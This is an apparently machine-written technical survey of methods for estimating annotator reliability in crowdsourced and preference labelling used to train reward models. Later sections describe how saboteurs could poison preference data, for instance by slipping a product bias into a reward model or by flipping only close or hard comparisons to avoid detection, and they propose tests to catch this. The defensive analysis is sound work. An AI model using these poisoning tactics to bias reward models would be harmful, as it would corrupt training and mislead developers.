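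A full confusion matrix needs more labels than a single accuracy because each row uses only the items in one true category. If 20% of items belong to a category, an annotator with 200 labels has about 40 in that row, and an entry of 0.7 has an interval of ±0.14. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the total number of labels must grow at least in proportion to the number of annotators times K², where K is the number of options, so going from two options to four roughly quadruples the labels needed. When labels are scarce, it is better to estimate one accuracy per annotator, or one per annotator for each true category.

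### When the model must infer the truth

Without an answer key, the model compares the annotator with other people who also make mistakes. Suppose an annotator with an accuracy of 0.7 labels 200 items, and the same two partners label all of them too. The approximation used earlier for three annotators gives these intervals:

| Accuracy of both partners | 95% interval | Shared items needed for ±0.06 |
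|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | ±0.06 | 200 |
| 0.9 | ±0.07 | 260 |
| 0.8 | ±0.09 | 410 |
| 0.7 | ±0.14 | 990 |
| 0.6 | ±0.40 | 8,100 |

The approximation is poor in the last row, but 200 labels are clearly almost useless there. The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to precision unless the partners are good. Having more partners can make up for weak ones. If nine people with an accuracy of 0.7 label an item independently, their majority is right 90% of the time.

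### A limit that applies to every method

Bonald and Combes proved a minimax bound, which limits how well even the best method can do on the hardest groups of annotators. It uses the scale s = 2p − 1 and assumes two equally common options. Each of J annotators labels each item with probability α. The difficulty depends on two numbers:

- a measures the help available to the worst-placed annotator. For each annotator, take the two most informative other people and compute √|s_i·s_j|. This must be at least a for everyone.
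- b is the least that all the s values can add up to.

Suppose a method should estimate every s to within ε, with a probability of failure below δ. Then it needs more items than the larger of

T₁ = c₁ · (1−a)/(α²a⁴ε²) · ln(1/(4δ))

T₂ = c₂ · (1−a)⁴(J−4)/(α²a²b²) · ln(1/(4δ))

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. With fewer items, there is always some group of annotators on which the method fails too often.

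T₁ is the number of items needed to estimate the size of each s. It contains α² because two annotators both label an item with probability α². Halving the share of items each annotator labels therefore quadruples the number of items needed and doubles the number of labels per annotator. T₁ also depends on the accuracy of an annotator's partners, through the factor a⁴. Moving from partners with an accuracy of 0.9 to partners with 0.7 halves a, which multiplies the number of items needed by at least 16.

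T₂ is the number needed to determine the sign, that is, to tell honest annotators from inverters. It grows as b shrinks, so a group needs far more data when honest annotators and inverters nearly balance. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 annotators and 10,000 items, with two skilled honest annotators, two equally skilled inverters and 46 annotators barely better than guessing. When the s values added up to 1, EM from a spectral start had an average worst error of 0.39 on the s scale, compared with 0.06 for their triangular estimator. When the sum was about 7, both errors were below 0.05.

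The triangular estimator's guarantee matches the bound except for constants and a logarithmic term in J, so no method's requirement can grow much more slowly. But the constants are too loose for planning. With a = 0.4, α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proof's constant gives a T₁ of about 740 items, or 74 labels per annotator, but estimating an accuracy of 0.7 to the same precision takes about 320 labels even with an answer key.

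Estimators can also do worse on real data than the theory predicts. Bonald and Combes removed annotators with fewer than 10 labels from six public datasets, because otherwise none of the algorithms consistently matched majority vote. On the textual-entailment data, where annotators averaged 49 labels, the triangular estimator still got 38% of items wrong, compared with 10% for majority vote. On the web search relevance data, where annotators averaged 88 labels, it got 3% wrong, compared with 14% for majority vote.

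### Deciding who labels what

Which annotators share items can matter as much as how many items they share. Suppose a project always pairs one expert with one crowdworker. If the experts have an s of 0.8 and the crowdworkers 0.4, every pair has an agreement score of 0.32. Swapping the two values gives the same score, so you couldn't tell which group is better even with unlimited data.

Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers*, give the general rule for two-choice items with symmetric errors. The rule treats annotators as points in a network, with a line between any two who share items. Given enough data, everyone's accuracy can be estimated if and only if the network is connected and contains a loop with an odd number of lines. The smallest such loop is three people who all overlap with one another. Once their accuracies are known, they can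 be used to estimate the accuracy of anyone connected to them. The expert–crowdworker design has only loops with an even number of lines, so it does not meet the rule's condition.

*Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (2019) gives a weaker condition: every separate part of the network must have an odd loop. This determines the size of every s, but each part needs its own assumption about who is honest. A link through an annotator who guesses carries no information, so a design should connect each annotator to the others by several routes.

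Suppose 100 annotators each label 200 comparisons. A project could divide the work in several ways:

| Design | Different comparisons | Overlap between two annotators | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teams of four | 5,000 | 200 within a team, none outside | Two bad members can dominate a team |
| Four random annotators per comparison | 5,000 | About 6 on average | Each pair's agreement rate is very noisy |
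| 40 comparisons for everyone, the rest labelled once | 16,040 | 40 | Only 40 labels per person test reliability |

Random assignment is usually the best of these designs for finding bad annotators. Six shared items give little information about any one pair, but each annotator has 600 pairings with other people's labels, and the model combines them. The third design covers three times as many comparisons. If most annotators are decent, the true labels of its shared items are nearly certain, but an estimated accuracy of 0.7 still has an interval of ±0.14. The shared items should also look like the others, because an annotator who recognises them can take more care over them.

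### What one label per comparison can show

With one label per comparison, the Dawid–Skene model learns nothing about accuracy if the two options are equally common. Let π be the share of comparisons where A is truly better. An annotator with accuracy p answers A with probability

πp + (1−π)(1−p)

When π is 0.5, this is 0.5 for every p, so a perfect annotator, a guesser and an inverter all choose A half the time. Preference projects usually randomise the sides, which sets π to 0.5.

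EM still returns an estimate when each item has only one label. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, point out that if EM starts from majority vote, it rates every annotator as perfect, because each item's only label is also its majority label. With π fixed at 0.5, EM returns any other starting accuracy unchanged.

When each item has only one label, you can still detect a fixed-answer spammer, who gives the same answer far more than half the time. Finding other kinds of bad annotator requires information beyond the labels.

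### Predicting the label from the content

Khetan and colleagues replace the missing second annotator with a classifier. Their algorithm, Model Bootstrapped EM, works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the raw labels.
2. Treat its predictions as the truth, and count each annotator's confusion matrix against them.
3. Use the matrices to compute how probable each possible true label is for each item.
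4. Retrain the classifier, weighting each possible label by its probability, and repeat.

Two rounds were enough in the experiments. The method works if the classifier learns patterns that most annotators share but can't memorise individual mistakes. Good annotators then agree with it more often than guessers do. A large network that memorises its training labels would make every annotator look perfect. It is safer to judge each annotator with a classifier trained only on the other annotators' labels.

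The new assumption is that an item's content determines its label and that the classifier can learn this relationship. In *Multi-annotator Deep Learning*, Herde, Huseljic and Sick (2023) also assume that some subset of annotators supplies labels good enough to tell all the categories apart.

In one test, 100 simulated annotators labelled 50,000 images in ten categories. Each image was labelled once, so each annotator labelled about 500. Every annotator was either always right or guessing. The resulting classifier was nearly as good as one trained with the true confusion matrices, which suggests that the estimated matrices were close. Khetan and colleagues' theorem requires far more labels, about 48,000 per annotator for 100 annotators and a 5% chance of failure.

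They also proved that for a fixed budget of two-choice labels, labeling each item once is best when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments this held at much lower accuracies too. But the result is about training a good classifier. A developer who also wants to catch saboteurs should have more than one annotator label some of the items, because with single labels every reliability estimate depends on the classifier being right.

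If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', they only bring the annotators' estimated accuracies closer together. For example, if the classifier is right 80% of the time, an annotator who is right 90% of the time agrees with it on 74% of items and a guesser agrees on 50%, so the better annotator still ranks higher. Poisoned labels are worse because they make the classifier repeat some annotators' mistakes. If saboteurs supply most of the labels on a narrow topic, the classifier learns their answers, and comparing annotators with it on that topic makes the saboteurs look accurate and the honest annotators look wrong.

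### Sharing a reward function

In preference data, a shared reward can take the classifier's place, as in the robot experiments described earlier. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives an example in which responses have true scores. For the same number of labels, its bound on the errors is smaller for a method that learns scores than for one that learns each pair separately.

This assumes that one scale fits everyone, so annotators look unreliable if they have different tastes or circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

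A model with too many reliability terms can also explain away any evidence. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability w, and sets the probability of the recorded choice to

1/2 + (w − 1/2)m

The value of m runs from −1, when the preference model assigns the choice a probability of 0 of being right, to 1, when it assigns a probability of 1. Because each choice has its own w, any ranking, even the reverse of the true one, can be made to fit the choices by setting w to 1 where the ranking agrees with a choice and 0 where it doesn't. The paper rules this out by assuming that most comparisons are reliable. Using one value per annotator leaves much less freedom, but still needs a similar assumption to fix the sign.

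Poisoned labels can distort a shared reward model without outnumbering the honest ones. Suppose saboteurs always favour responses that mention some product, and honest annotators have no view on the product. The only consistent signal about it then comes from the saboteurs, so the reward model learns to favour responses that mention it, and the saboteurs' later choices agree with the model.

### Asking the same question again

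A project can also check whether each annotator is consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a reliability score based on whether answers stay the same over time, under different wording and when the order changes. It suggests combining these measures in a weighted average, or using the lowest one so that a single serious inconsistency is disqualifying.

To estimate accuracy from consistency, we must assume that an annotator makes mistakes independently each time. Someone with accuracy p then gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1−p)². This is 0.82 for an accuracy of 0.9, but only 0.58 for an accuracy of 0.7, which is hard to distinguish from a guesser's 0.50 without many repeats. People may also remember their first answer or hold a stable but mistaken view, and both make them look more accurate than they are.

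Showing annotators the same comparison twice is a good way to find people who answer at random. Swapping the sides the second time also exposes anyone who always picks the left. But repeats can't distinguish an inverter with an accuracy of 0.1 from an honest annotator with an accuracy of 0.9, because both are equally consistent. This check uses no reference model, so poisoned labels could corrupt it only indirectly, for example if a poisoned model chose which comparisons to repeat.

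### Knowing which model wrote each response

In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) consider chatbot users who occasionally choose between two responses to their own question. Nobody else labels the same comparison, and the developer can't easily insert test questions. Cai and Li propose generating the responses with two different models. If one model is better, attentive users should choose its responses more often, while careless users should split their choices evenly.

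Let μ be the probability that A's response is better, and η a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The user chooses A with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

This is the single-label formula above with μ in place of π and η in place of 2p − 1. Labelling the responses by the model that wrote them, instead of by their side of the screen, moves the share away from 0.5, so the annotator's accuracy can be estimated again.

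The choices alone can't separate μ from η. Users choose A 60% of the time if μ is 0.6 and everyone is fully attentive, but also if μ is 1 and everyone has an η of 0.2, so the developer has to know something about μ in advance. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons, and in their simulations they used a reward model to estimate μ.

The simulation had 400 users with 50 comparisons each, and DPO training used only the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the original model. The second column is calculated from the formula above for a user whose η is 0.5.

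| μ | Comparisons needed to estimate η to ±0.2 | Win rate, no filter | Filter by estimated η | Filter by true η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 80 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 390 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | No number is enough | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, filtering gains nothing. A moderate gap in quality between them was enough for filtering to improve training, although 50 comparisons give a poor estimate of any one user's reliability. All the users were simulated to behave as the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on real people.

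The method also assumes that everyone asks similar questions. Suppose A wins 74% of comparisons overall but only 55% on poetry. A fully attentive user who asks only about poetry would get an estimated η of about 0.2. Like MACE's θ, η can't go below 0, so the developer needs the raw share of choices to tell a user who inverts their choices from one who guesses. A saboteur who recognises the better model's style can also choose it every time without judging the responses.

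A poisoned reward model could do more damage by giving the wrong μ. If A is better 60% of the time but the reward model's estimate is 40%, attentive users seem to prefer the worse model. The method would discard their choices and keep those of people who prefer B.

### Shrinking estimates from few labels

When an annotator has few labels, it is usually better to pull the estimate towards the group's average. For an annotator with k correct labels out of n, a simple version is

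(k + m·g)/(n + m)

where g is the group's average accuracy and m is the number of imaginary labels that the average counts for. This is the posterior mean under a Beta prior, the two-category case of the Dirichlet priors described earlier. If k comes from inferred labels, it is a sum of probabilities.

If g is 0.75 and m is 20, an annotator who is right on 4 of 10 items gets an estimate of 0.63 instead of 0.40, while one who is right on 80 of 200 gets 0.43. An m of 20 implies that true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.09. If annotators' accuracies vary more than that, m should be smaller.

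Cai and Li tested how well a model can learn the prior from the data, using simulated users whose attentiveness followed a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 5. The estimates were 3.61 and 5.50 with 200 users and 50 comparisons each, and 3.01 and 5.02 with 800 users and 200 comparisons each. Another option is to use information about the annotators, such as years of clinical experience, as Herde and colleagues do. This information can help in assigning work to newcomers, but it is a poor basis for accusing an annotator of being unreliable.

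Shrinkage reduces the average error, and it would probably remove much of the tail of low scores that Huang and colleagues found among MultiPref annotators with few labels. But it can also make a saboteur look like someone who is guessing. Under the prior above, an annotator who is wrong on 9 of 10 items gets an estimate of 0.53.

A prior with two separate groups leads to a very different conclusion. Suppose 98% of annotators have an accuracy of 0.75 and 2% are inverters with an accuracy of 0.1. An annotator who gets 9 of 10 labels wrong is then more than 99% likely to be an inverter, though an inverter may only have misread the scale. If sabotage is a concern, the prior should include a small group of inverters. The developer should give such an annotator more overlapping comparisons before acting on the estimate, because ten labels are very few and screening hundreds of people will produce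 some false alarms.

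## Allowing for hard and ambiguous items

The Dawid–Skene model treats all items in the same category as equally hard. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) points out that this assumption suits a batch of similar items but not an exam in which every question is different.

The assumption can be unfair to annotators. Suppose two equally skilled people are each right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. One gets four easy items for every hard one, and the other gets the reverse. Their accuracies are 0.88 and 0.67, so the first person's votes get a weight of 1.99 and the second person's only 0.71. Random assignment mostly prevents this, but if a project sends its hardest items to its best annotators, they can end up with the lowest reliability estimates.

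### GLAD

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). It gives every item a number of its own. Annotator j gives the true label for item i with probability

σ(α_j·β_i)

Here α_j is the annotator's skill, which is zero for a guesser and negative for an inverter. The item's easiness, β_i, is always positive. As β_i approaches zero, everyone's chance of being right approaches 0.5. (The Boltzmann-rational model in an earlier section used β for the annotator instead.)

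The table shows how often a good and a weak annotator make mistakes under this formula.

| | Easy item (β = 2) | Hard item (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Good annotator (α = 1.5) is wrong | 4.7% | 42.6% |
| Weak annotator (α = 0.5) is wrong | 26.9% | 47.5% |
| Ratio | 5.7 | 1.1 |

In GLAD, a mistake on an easy item is strong evidence that the annotator is weak, while a mistake on a hard one barely lowers the annotator's estimated ability.

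Whitehill and colleagues fit GLAD by EM, using gradient ascent in the M-step because no formula gives the best α and β directly. They also put a prior on each parameter, because without one an item whose annotators all agree could get an infinite β. *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) points out that difficulty is much harder to estimate than skill because items usually far outnumber annotators. For MultiPref, GLAD would have to estimate 10,461 values of β, each from four labels.

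Difficulty affects the inferred labels only indirectly. If the two options are equally common, the log-odds on A are

β_i × (sum of α over votes for A − sum of α over votes for B)

Since β_i is positive, for given skill estimates it can raise or lower the model's confidence but can't change which answer is most probable. GLAD therefore infers better labels only if allowing for difficulty improves its estimates of skill.

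As Hosseini and colleagues note, the Boltzmann-rational model has the same form, with the gap between two responses' scores in place of β_i. But the scores also have to fit other comparisons, so a few votes on one comparison have less influence on how hard it looks.

### Accuracy that depends on the kind of item

Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as a version of item-response theory for tests without an answer key. Psychologists developed that theory to measure students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty). As a question gets harder, this probability approaches 0, whereas in GLAD it approaches 0.5. GLAD's limit is more sensible for a two-choice question that leaves people guessing. It is wrong for a misleading question, such as a comparison where most people choose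 a persuasive but false answer. It is also wrong when there are more than two options, because guessers are then right less than half the time. *GPM* (2020) repeats this last criticism.

Both models still rank annotators in one order for all items. In 2010, Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, let the order change. They represent each image as a point x_i whose coordinates stand for visual features, and give each annotator a set of weights w_j and a threshold τ_j. The probability of a "yes" is

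Φ(w_j·x_i − τ_j)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. An image is hard for an annotator if it lies close to that person's dividing line, and the same image may be easy for someone who looks at other features.

Welinder and colleagues tested their model on synthetic creatures called greebles, which some annotators were told to classify by height and others by colour. The model recovered the two groups from the labels alone. It also identified a few annotators who had misread an ambiguous instruction and given inverted answers, and it reversed their votes. When the researchers asked people which photographs contained a duck, the annotators fell into roughly three groups. One picked out only ducks, one also counted grebes, and one counted ducks, grebes and geese. A model that gives each annotator a single accuracy score would rate two of these groups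 as less reliable because they consistently applied a different definition of "duck".

*A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (Kim, Lee and Chung, 2021) assigns every annotator and every item to one of d types, and lets an annotator's accuracy on an item depend on both types. Someone who knows nothing about baseball may still judge questions about footballers well. The paper's algorithms first cluster the annotators, then identify which clusters to trust for each item. On images of athletes and films labelled through Mechanical Turk, these algorithms inferred labels better than methods that rank annotators in the same order of skill for every item. But the model restricts every accuracy to between 0.5 and 1, so it cannot represent an inverter.

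The model can directly use what the developer knows about each item, such as its topic or length. Koreddi and Sowrupilli (2026), in *DS-Compatible Log-Linear Reliability with KL-Prox EM*, start from an ordinary Dawid–Skene fit. They add a correction based on the item's features to the logarithm of each entry in the confusion matrix, then rescale each row to sum to one. For example, suppose an annotator's row for true A is (0.9, 0.1), and the correction for medical questions subtracts 1.5 from the first logarithm. The row for medical questions becomes (0.67, 0.33). They prove that the matrices are identifiable, except for the order of the categories, if the initial diagonals are large and the features vary enough. In their experiments, which combined labels from multiple agents, the method improved the calibration of the inferred probabilities, but they did not test how well it judges human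 annotators. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* describes Theodon, a related model at Meta in which accuracy depends on a classifier's score for the item. Theodon improved a standard measure of label prediction by 1–4% over existing methods.

These models could reveal that an annotator who is right 90% of the time in general is right only 10% of the time on one topic, but they need many more labels to do it. If an annotator's 200 labels are spread evenly over ten topics, each topic has 20, which the previous section showed is too few to tell a guesser from an excellent annotator.

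### Where difficulty terms improved the labels

The table gives the percentage of labels inferred correctly in three experiments. The first two are from Whitehill and colleagues and the third from Welinder and colleagues.

| Data | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | Welinder and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated easy and hard images | 88.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 | – |
| Genuine or social smiles | 71.9 | – | 78.1 | – |
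| Photographs with or without ducks | 68.3 | – | 60.4 | 75.4 |

In the simulation, 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them hard. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but with that ratio a majority vote would almost never be wrong. The reported error rates fit the reverse ratio, or about two good annotators among the 50.

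Over all the images, the good annotators have an accuracy of 0.975 and the bad ones 0.77, so a model with one accuracy per person gives a good annotator's vote about three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, the correct ratio is about 18 to 1. The model gives the bad annotators too much weight there because the easy images raise their overall accuracy well above their accuracy on the hard ones.

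The result on smiles is weaker evidence for the difficulty term, because Whitehill and colleagues compared GLAD only with majority vote. Dawid–Skene might have done just as well.

On the duck photographs, GLAD did worse than majority vote. It has no term for bias, so annotators who all count grebes as ducks agree with one another and can look skilled. In simulations, Welinder and colleagues found that GLAD did worse than majority vote when annotators' biases varied a lot. They also found that Dawid–Skene did worse when a higher share of the images were difficult. *GPM* reports that Dawid–Skene has generally been more reliable than GLAD in comparisons on real data. *Knowledge Learning with Crowdsourcing* (2022) calls GLAD's results on real data unsatisfactory and blames the logistic formula, which real errors rarely follow.

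A difficulty term seems worth adding when items vary widely in difficulty, each item has many labels, and annotators agree on what the categories mean. With four labels per item, it is usually safer to leave the term out and assign items to annotators at random.

### Hard items and ambiguous items

A hard item has a right answer that is difficult to find, while an ambiguous item has no right answer. Both kinds appear in Welinder and colleagues' test, where annotators had to choose the ellipses that were more vertical than horizontal. An ellipse tilted at 46° is hard, but one at exactly 45° is ambiguous.

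GLAD doesn't separate hard items from ambiguous ones, because a β near zero could mean either. This can make the model far too confident. Suppose 60% of careful people would call an item A and 40% would call it B, and each annotator records their own view correctly 90% of the time. About 58 of 100 labels will be A. A model that assumes one true label and equally skilled annotators fits an accuracy of 0.58 and gives A a probability of over 99%. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) describes a version of GLAD that avoids this problem. In this version, each item has a distribution of subjective labels. Each annotator draws a view from that distribution and reports it with some error, so the inferred answer can remain a 60–40 split.

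Votes from equally skilled annotators can't show whether an item is hard or ambiguous. The best evidence is how the split changes with skill. Better annotators should converge on one answer if the item is hard but remain divided if it is ambiguous. MultiPref has two expert and two crowdworker labels per comparison, which is enough for this check only across large groups of comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model represents both hard and ambiguous comparisons with a small score gap. A gap of 0.2 predicts a 55–45 split, which could arise because the two responses are almost equally good or because one contains a serious error that few annotators notice. In the second case, the fitted gap is much too small. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the model for how well an annotator can be expected to judge a response. In a setting where feedback was likely to be unreliable,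 the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

### How much evidence a close comparison carries

Suppose honest annotators prefer response A with probability h, and an equally skilled inverter prefers it with probability 1 − h. On average, each label changes the log-odds between "honest" and "inverter" in the right direction by

(2h − 1)·ln(h/(1−h))

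The unit is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Honest annotators who prefer A | Score gap | Evidence per label (nats) | Labels needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.76 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.34 | 14 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.08 | 57 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 230 |

A label at 95% carries about 130 times as much evidence as one at 55%. For small gaps, the evidence is roughly half the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the evidence to about a quarter. These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows h.

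Sabotage confined to close comparisons is therefore very hard to detect. Suppose an annotator labels 400 comparisons on which 90% of honest people agree and 100 on which 55% do. An honest annotator matches the more popular answer about 415 times. An annotator who reverses their answers only on the close comparisons matches it about 405 times, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 8. Even a test designed to detect this behaviour would get only 2 nats of evidence from the 100 close labels. If one annotator in 100 behaves this way, that evidence would raise the probability that a particular annotator is doing so from 1% to about 7%.

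The BoRaEM algorithm of Shejole and colleagues is even less sensitive to these flips, because its reliability formula sums the score gaps, and close comparisons add little to the sum. In this example, inverting all 100 close comparisons lowers the annotator's estimated reliability by about 1.1%.

Sabotage can also make GLAD overestimate an item's difficulty, even when the item is clear. Suppose five annotators with an α of 1.5 label an item, and the model treats the majority's answer as true. With the priors that Whitehill and colleagues used, a unanimous vote gives a β of about 3.3 and a predicted error rate below 1% for each annotator. If two of the five flip their answers, β falls to about 0.85, which means the model rates the item as harder. The predicted error rate rises to 22%, so the two flips look like ordinary mistakes.

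### When flips on close comparisons do harm

Missing this kind of sabotage may not matter much, because a flip on a close comparison usually does little damage. Brocai and Becker (2026) make this argument about language models used as judges in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, flipping one choice changes the log-likelihood by exactly the size of the score gap, so a flip between near-equals barely changes it. They simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of comparisons and differed only in which comparisons they disagreed on. The rankings got much worse as the disagreements moved to pairs that were far apart in score.

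Their experiments with six real models on two sets of texts support this. They showed each pair twice, with the order reversed, and checked whether the judge chose the same text both times. Consistency on the pairs that were furthest apart had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for the closest pairs. On one dataset, Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 9% of the closest pairs, but its ranking matched the human one almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did.

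None of these judges was trying to do damage, though, and the argument depends on flips averaging out. It works well when annotators invert their answers independently. If 5% of annotators invert a comparison that honest people split 55–45, the split becomes 54.5–45.5 and the estimated gap falls from 0.20 to 0.18.

Flips don't average out if they all favour one topic or trait. In the earlier example, saboteurs favour responses that mention a product. Suppose honest annotators have no view on the mention, while saboteurs supply 5% of the labels and always choose the response with the mention when the two are otherwise equal. That response then wins 52.5% of the time, and the reward model learns a bonus of about 0.10 for the mention. Even this small bonus trains the language model to mention the product wherever doing so doesn't lower the rest of its reward. On a narrow topic where saboteurs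 supply a quarter of the labels, the bonus is about 0.51.

The argument also fails for comparisons that look close only because they are hard. Suppose one response contains a subtle but dangerous error, and 55% of honest annotators choose the sound one. If 9% of all annotators recognise the error and deliberately choose the flawed response, the votes split about evenly. If 95% of honest annotators chose correctly, an even split would require 47% of all annotators to do this. The fitted gap is small both for the hard comparison and for one between two equally good responses, but the developer loses far more on the hard one.

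### Tests that would reveal it

A developer can test whether an annotator favours a trait by taking the close comparisons in which only one response has it and counting how often the annotator chose that response. An annotator with no preference for the trait should choose it about 50 times in 100, so 65 would be three standard deviations too many. An ordinary reliability estimate would not reveal this preference if the fitted gaps were zero, because either choice would then be equally probable at any level of reliability.

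A model can run the same test on all the data at once. Shejole and colleagues describe BARP, a model that adds a term for each annotator's bias towards a group of items. An annotator with a bias of 0.6 towards the trait chooses the response with the trait 65% of the time when the two responses are equally good. If the response without the trait is better by 3, the bias raises the chance of choosing the one with the trait only from 5% to 8%. A modest constant bias therefore shows up mostly in close comparisons, so the developer needs to look there. FactorBT could serve a similar purpose if its list of irrelevant features included the trait as well as the side of the screen.

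Both approaches find only traits that someone has thought to list, and a long list produces false alarms. Testing 227 annotators for 20 traits means 4,540 tests, and about 12 would exceed three standard deviations in either direction by chance. An honest annotator who likes a trait would also stand out, and new comparisons involving that trait can rule out chance but not a sincere preference.

For hard comparisons, the developer needs reference labels from experts who have had time to find the error. An honest annotator who is right 55% of the time would almost never get 20 such comparisons all wrong, whereas someone who recognises the errors and deliberately chooses the flawed answers would. These test items should look like ordinary close comparisons, because a saboteur who flips only close ones will pass a test made up of obvious ones.

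## Telling honest minorities from unreliable annotators

A model that assumes one true label per item treats consistent disagreement as error. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators share one view and the other 20 share another. The two groups prefer the same response in half the comparisons and opposite responses in the rest, and everyone chooses the wrong response by mistake 10% of the time. A minority member then matches the majority's preference in 90% of the comparisons where the groups agree and 10% of those where they disagree. The Dawid–Skene model takes the majority's answer as the truth, so it estimates this person's accuracy as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as for a spammer who answers at random. The full confusion matrix doesn't distinguish the two either, because if the responses are placed on random sides, both people have rows of (0.5, 0.5).

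All 20 minority members therefore get a weight of zero. The model ignores their votes even on the plain comparisons, where they are usually right, and assigns near certainty to the majority's view on the contested ones. If three quarters of the comparisons were contested, the minority members' estimated accuracy would fall to 0.3, and the model would reverse their votes on the plain comparisons too. If only a fifth were contested, their estimated accuracy would be 0.74 and most checks would not flag them, but each of their votes would have less than half the weight of a majority member's.

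The two kinds of annotator differ on the plain comparisons. On 40 of them, a minority member matches the majority about 36 times and a guesser about 20. An analyst can therefore tell them apart by recomputing everyone's accuracy using only the items on which nearly everyone else agrees. This requires many labels per item. If only three other people labelled each item, the items on which all three agreed would still include many contested ones, and the minority member would match the three on only 62% of the items kept.

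### Filters tested on known spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters remove spammers or dissenters. They needed datasets that kept every individual label and recorded which annotators the collectors had judged to be spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were usable. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for example, were unusable because they don't mark spammers.

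| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Safety of chatbot conversations | Their own experience of crowdwork |
| Items, all answered by everyone | 350 | 16 |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Marked as spam | 19 | 40 |
| Classified correctly if nobody is removed | 85% | 81% |

The filters ranked annotators by a score and removed the lowest. Three scores were used: MACE's θ, the annotator's average Cohen's κ with everyone else, and a score from the CrowdTruth framework. CrowdTruth multiplies an annotator's agreement with other individuals by that annotator's agreement with the combined answer, and it gives disagreement less weight on items that divide people. The baseline was a random ranking.

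The main measure was the share of annotators each filter correctly classified as spammers or not. Since most annotators are honest, a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are marked as spammers. On DICES-350, MACE and κ did better than removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, while CrowdTruth soon did worse. The best results came from removing only the lowest 2–4%, or two to five people, which left in at least 14 of the 19 spammers.

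On the MTurk survey, no filter did better than keeping everyone, at any cut-off. The filters may still have ranked spammers lower than chance would, but at least half of the people they removed were honest according to the marks. Part of the problem is probably that MACE has to estimate seven parameters for each person from only 16 answers. MACE also assumes that each question has a single right answer, which these questions don't have because they ask for opinions.

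Removing more annotators also distorted the data. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest. All three filters eventually moved each item's average answer away from the average among annotators not marked as spammers, but on the MTurk survey the shift stayed small until the filters had removed about 5% of annotators.

Most of the annotators marked as spammers resembled everyone else in their scores and in how much their answers varied. Those who stood out varied their answers unusually little. Filters based on agreement are bad at catching them, because someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others more often than a sincere dissenter does.

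Tests with simulated spammers confirmed the problem. All three filters were good at finding spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and κ failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them on DICES-350 but failed on the MTurk survey, where the same answer was the most common one on most questions. The spammers' answers therefore usually matched the ones MACE inferred to be correct, so it rated them as highly competent.

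These results depend on the spam marks, which came from the teams that collected the data. According to Fleisig and colleagues, those teams combined manual checks with evidence from the answers, attention checks and metadata about each person's work. Honest people sometimes fail attention checks, so some marks may be wrong, and some of the spammers who "looked like everyone else" may have been honest. The marks are also partly circular, because repeating one answer makes someone easy to mark as a spammer.

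The study is therefore good evidence that these filters remove many people who passed every other check. It is weaker evidence about how spammers behave, and no evidence about saboteurs. Confessions would be a better standard, but the data on the Phrase Detectives players who admitted to spamming is no longer available.

### One shared truth, and a test of it

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about local customs without knowing the right answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a solution called cultural consensus theory. Informant i knows the answer to a question with probability D_i and otherwise guesses among L options. Two informants then give matching answers with probability

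D_i·D_j + (1 − D_i·D_j)/L

With two options, this is the earlier agreement formula for finding accuracies, with D in place of s. The "truth" here is whatever the group believes. The model assumes everyone belongs to one culture, and Romney and colleagues warn against applying it to idiosyncratic preferences.

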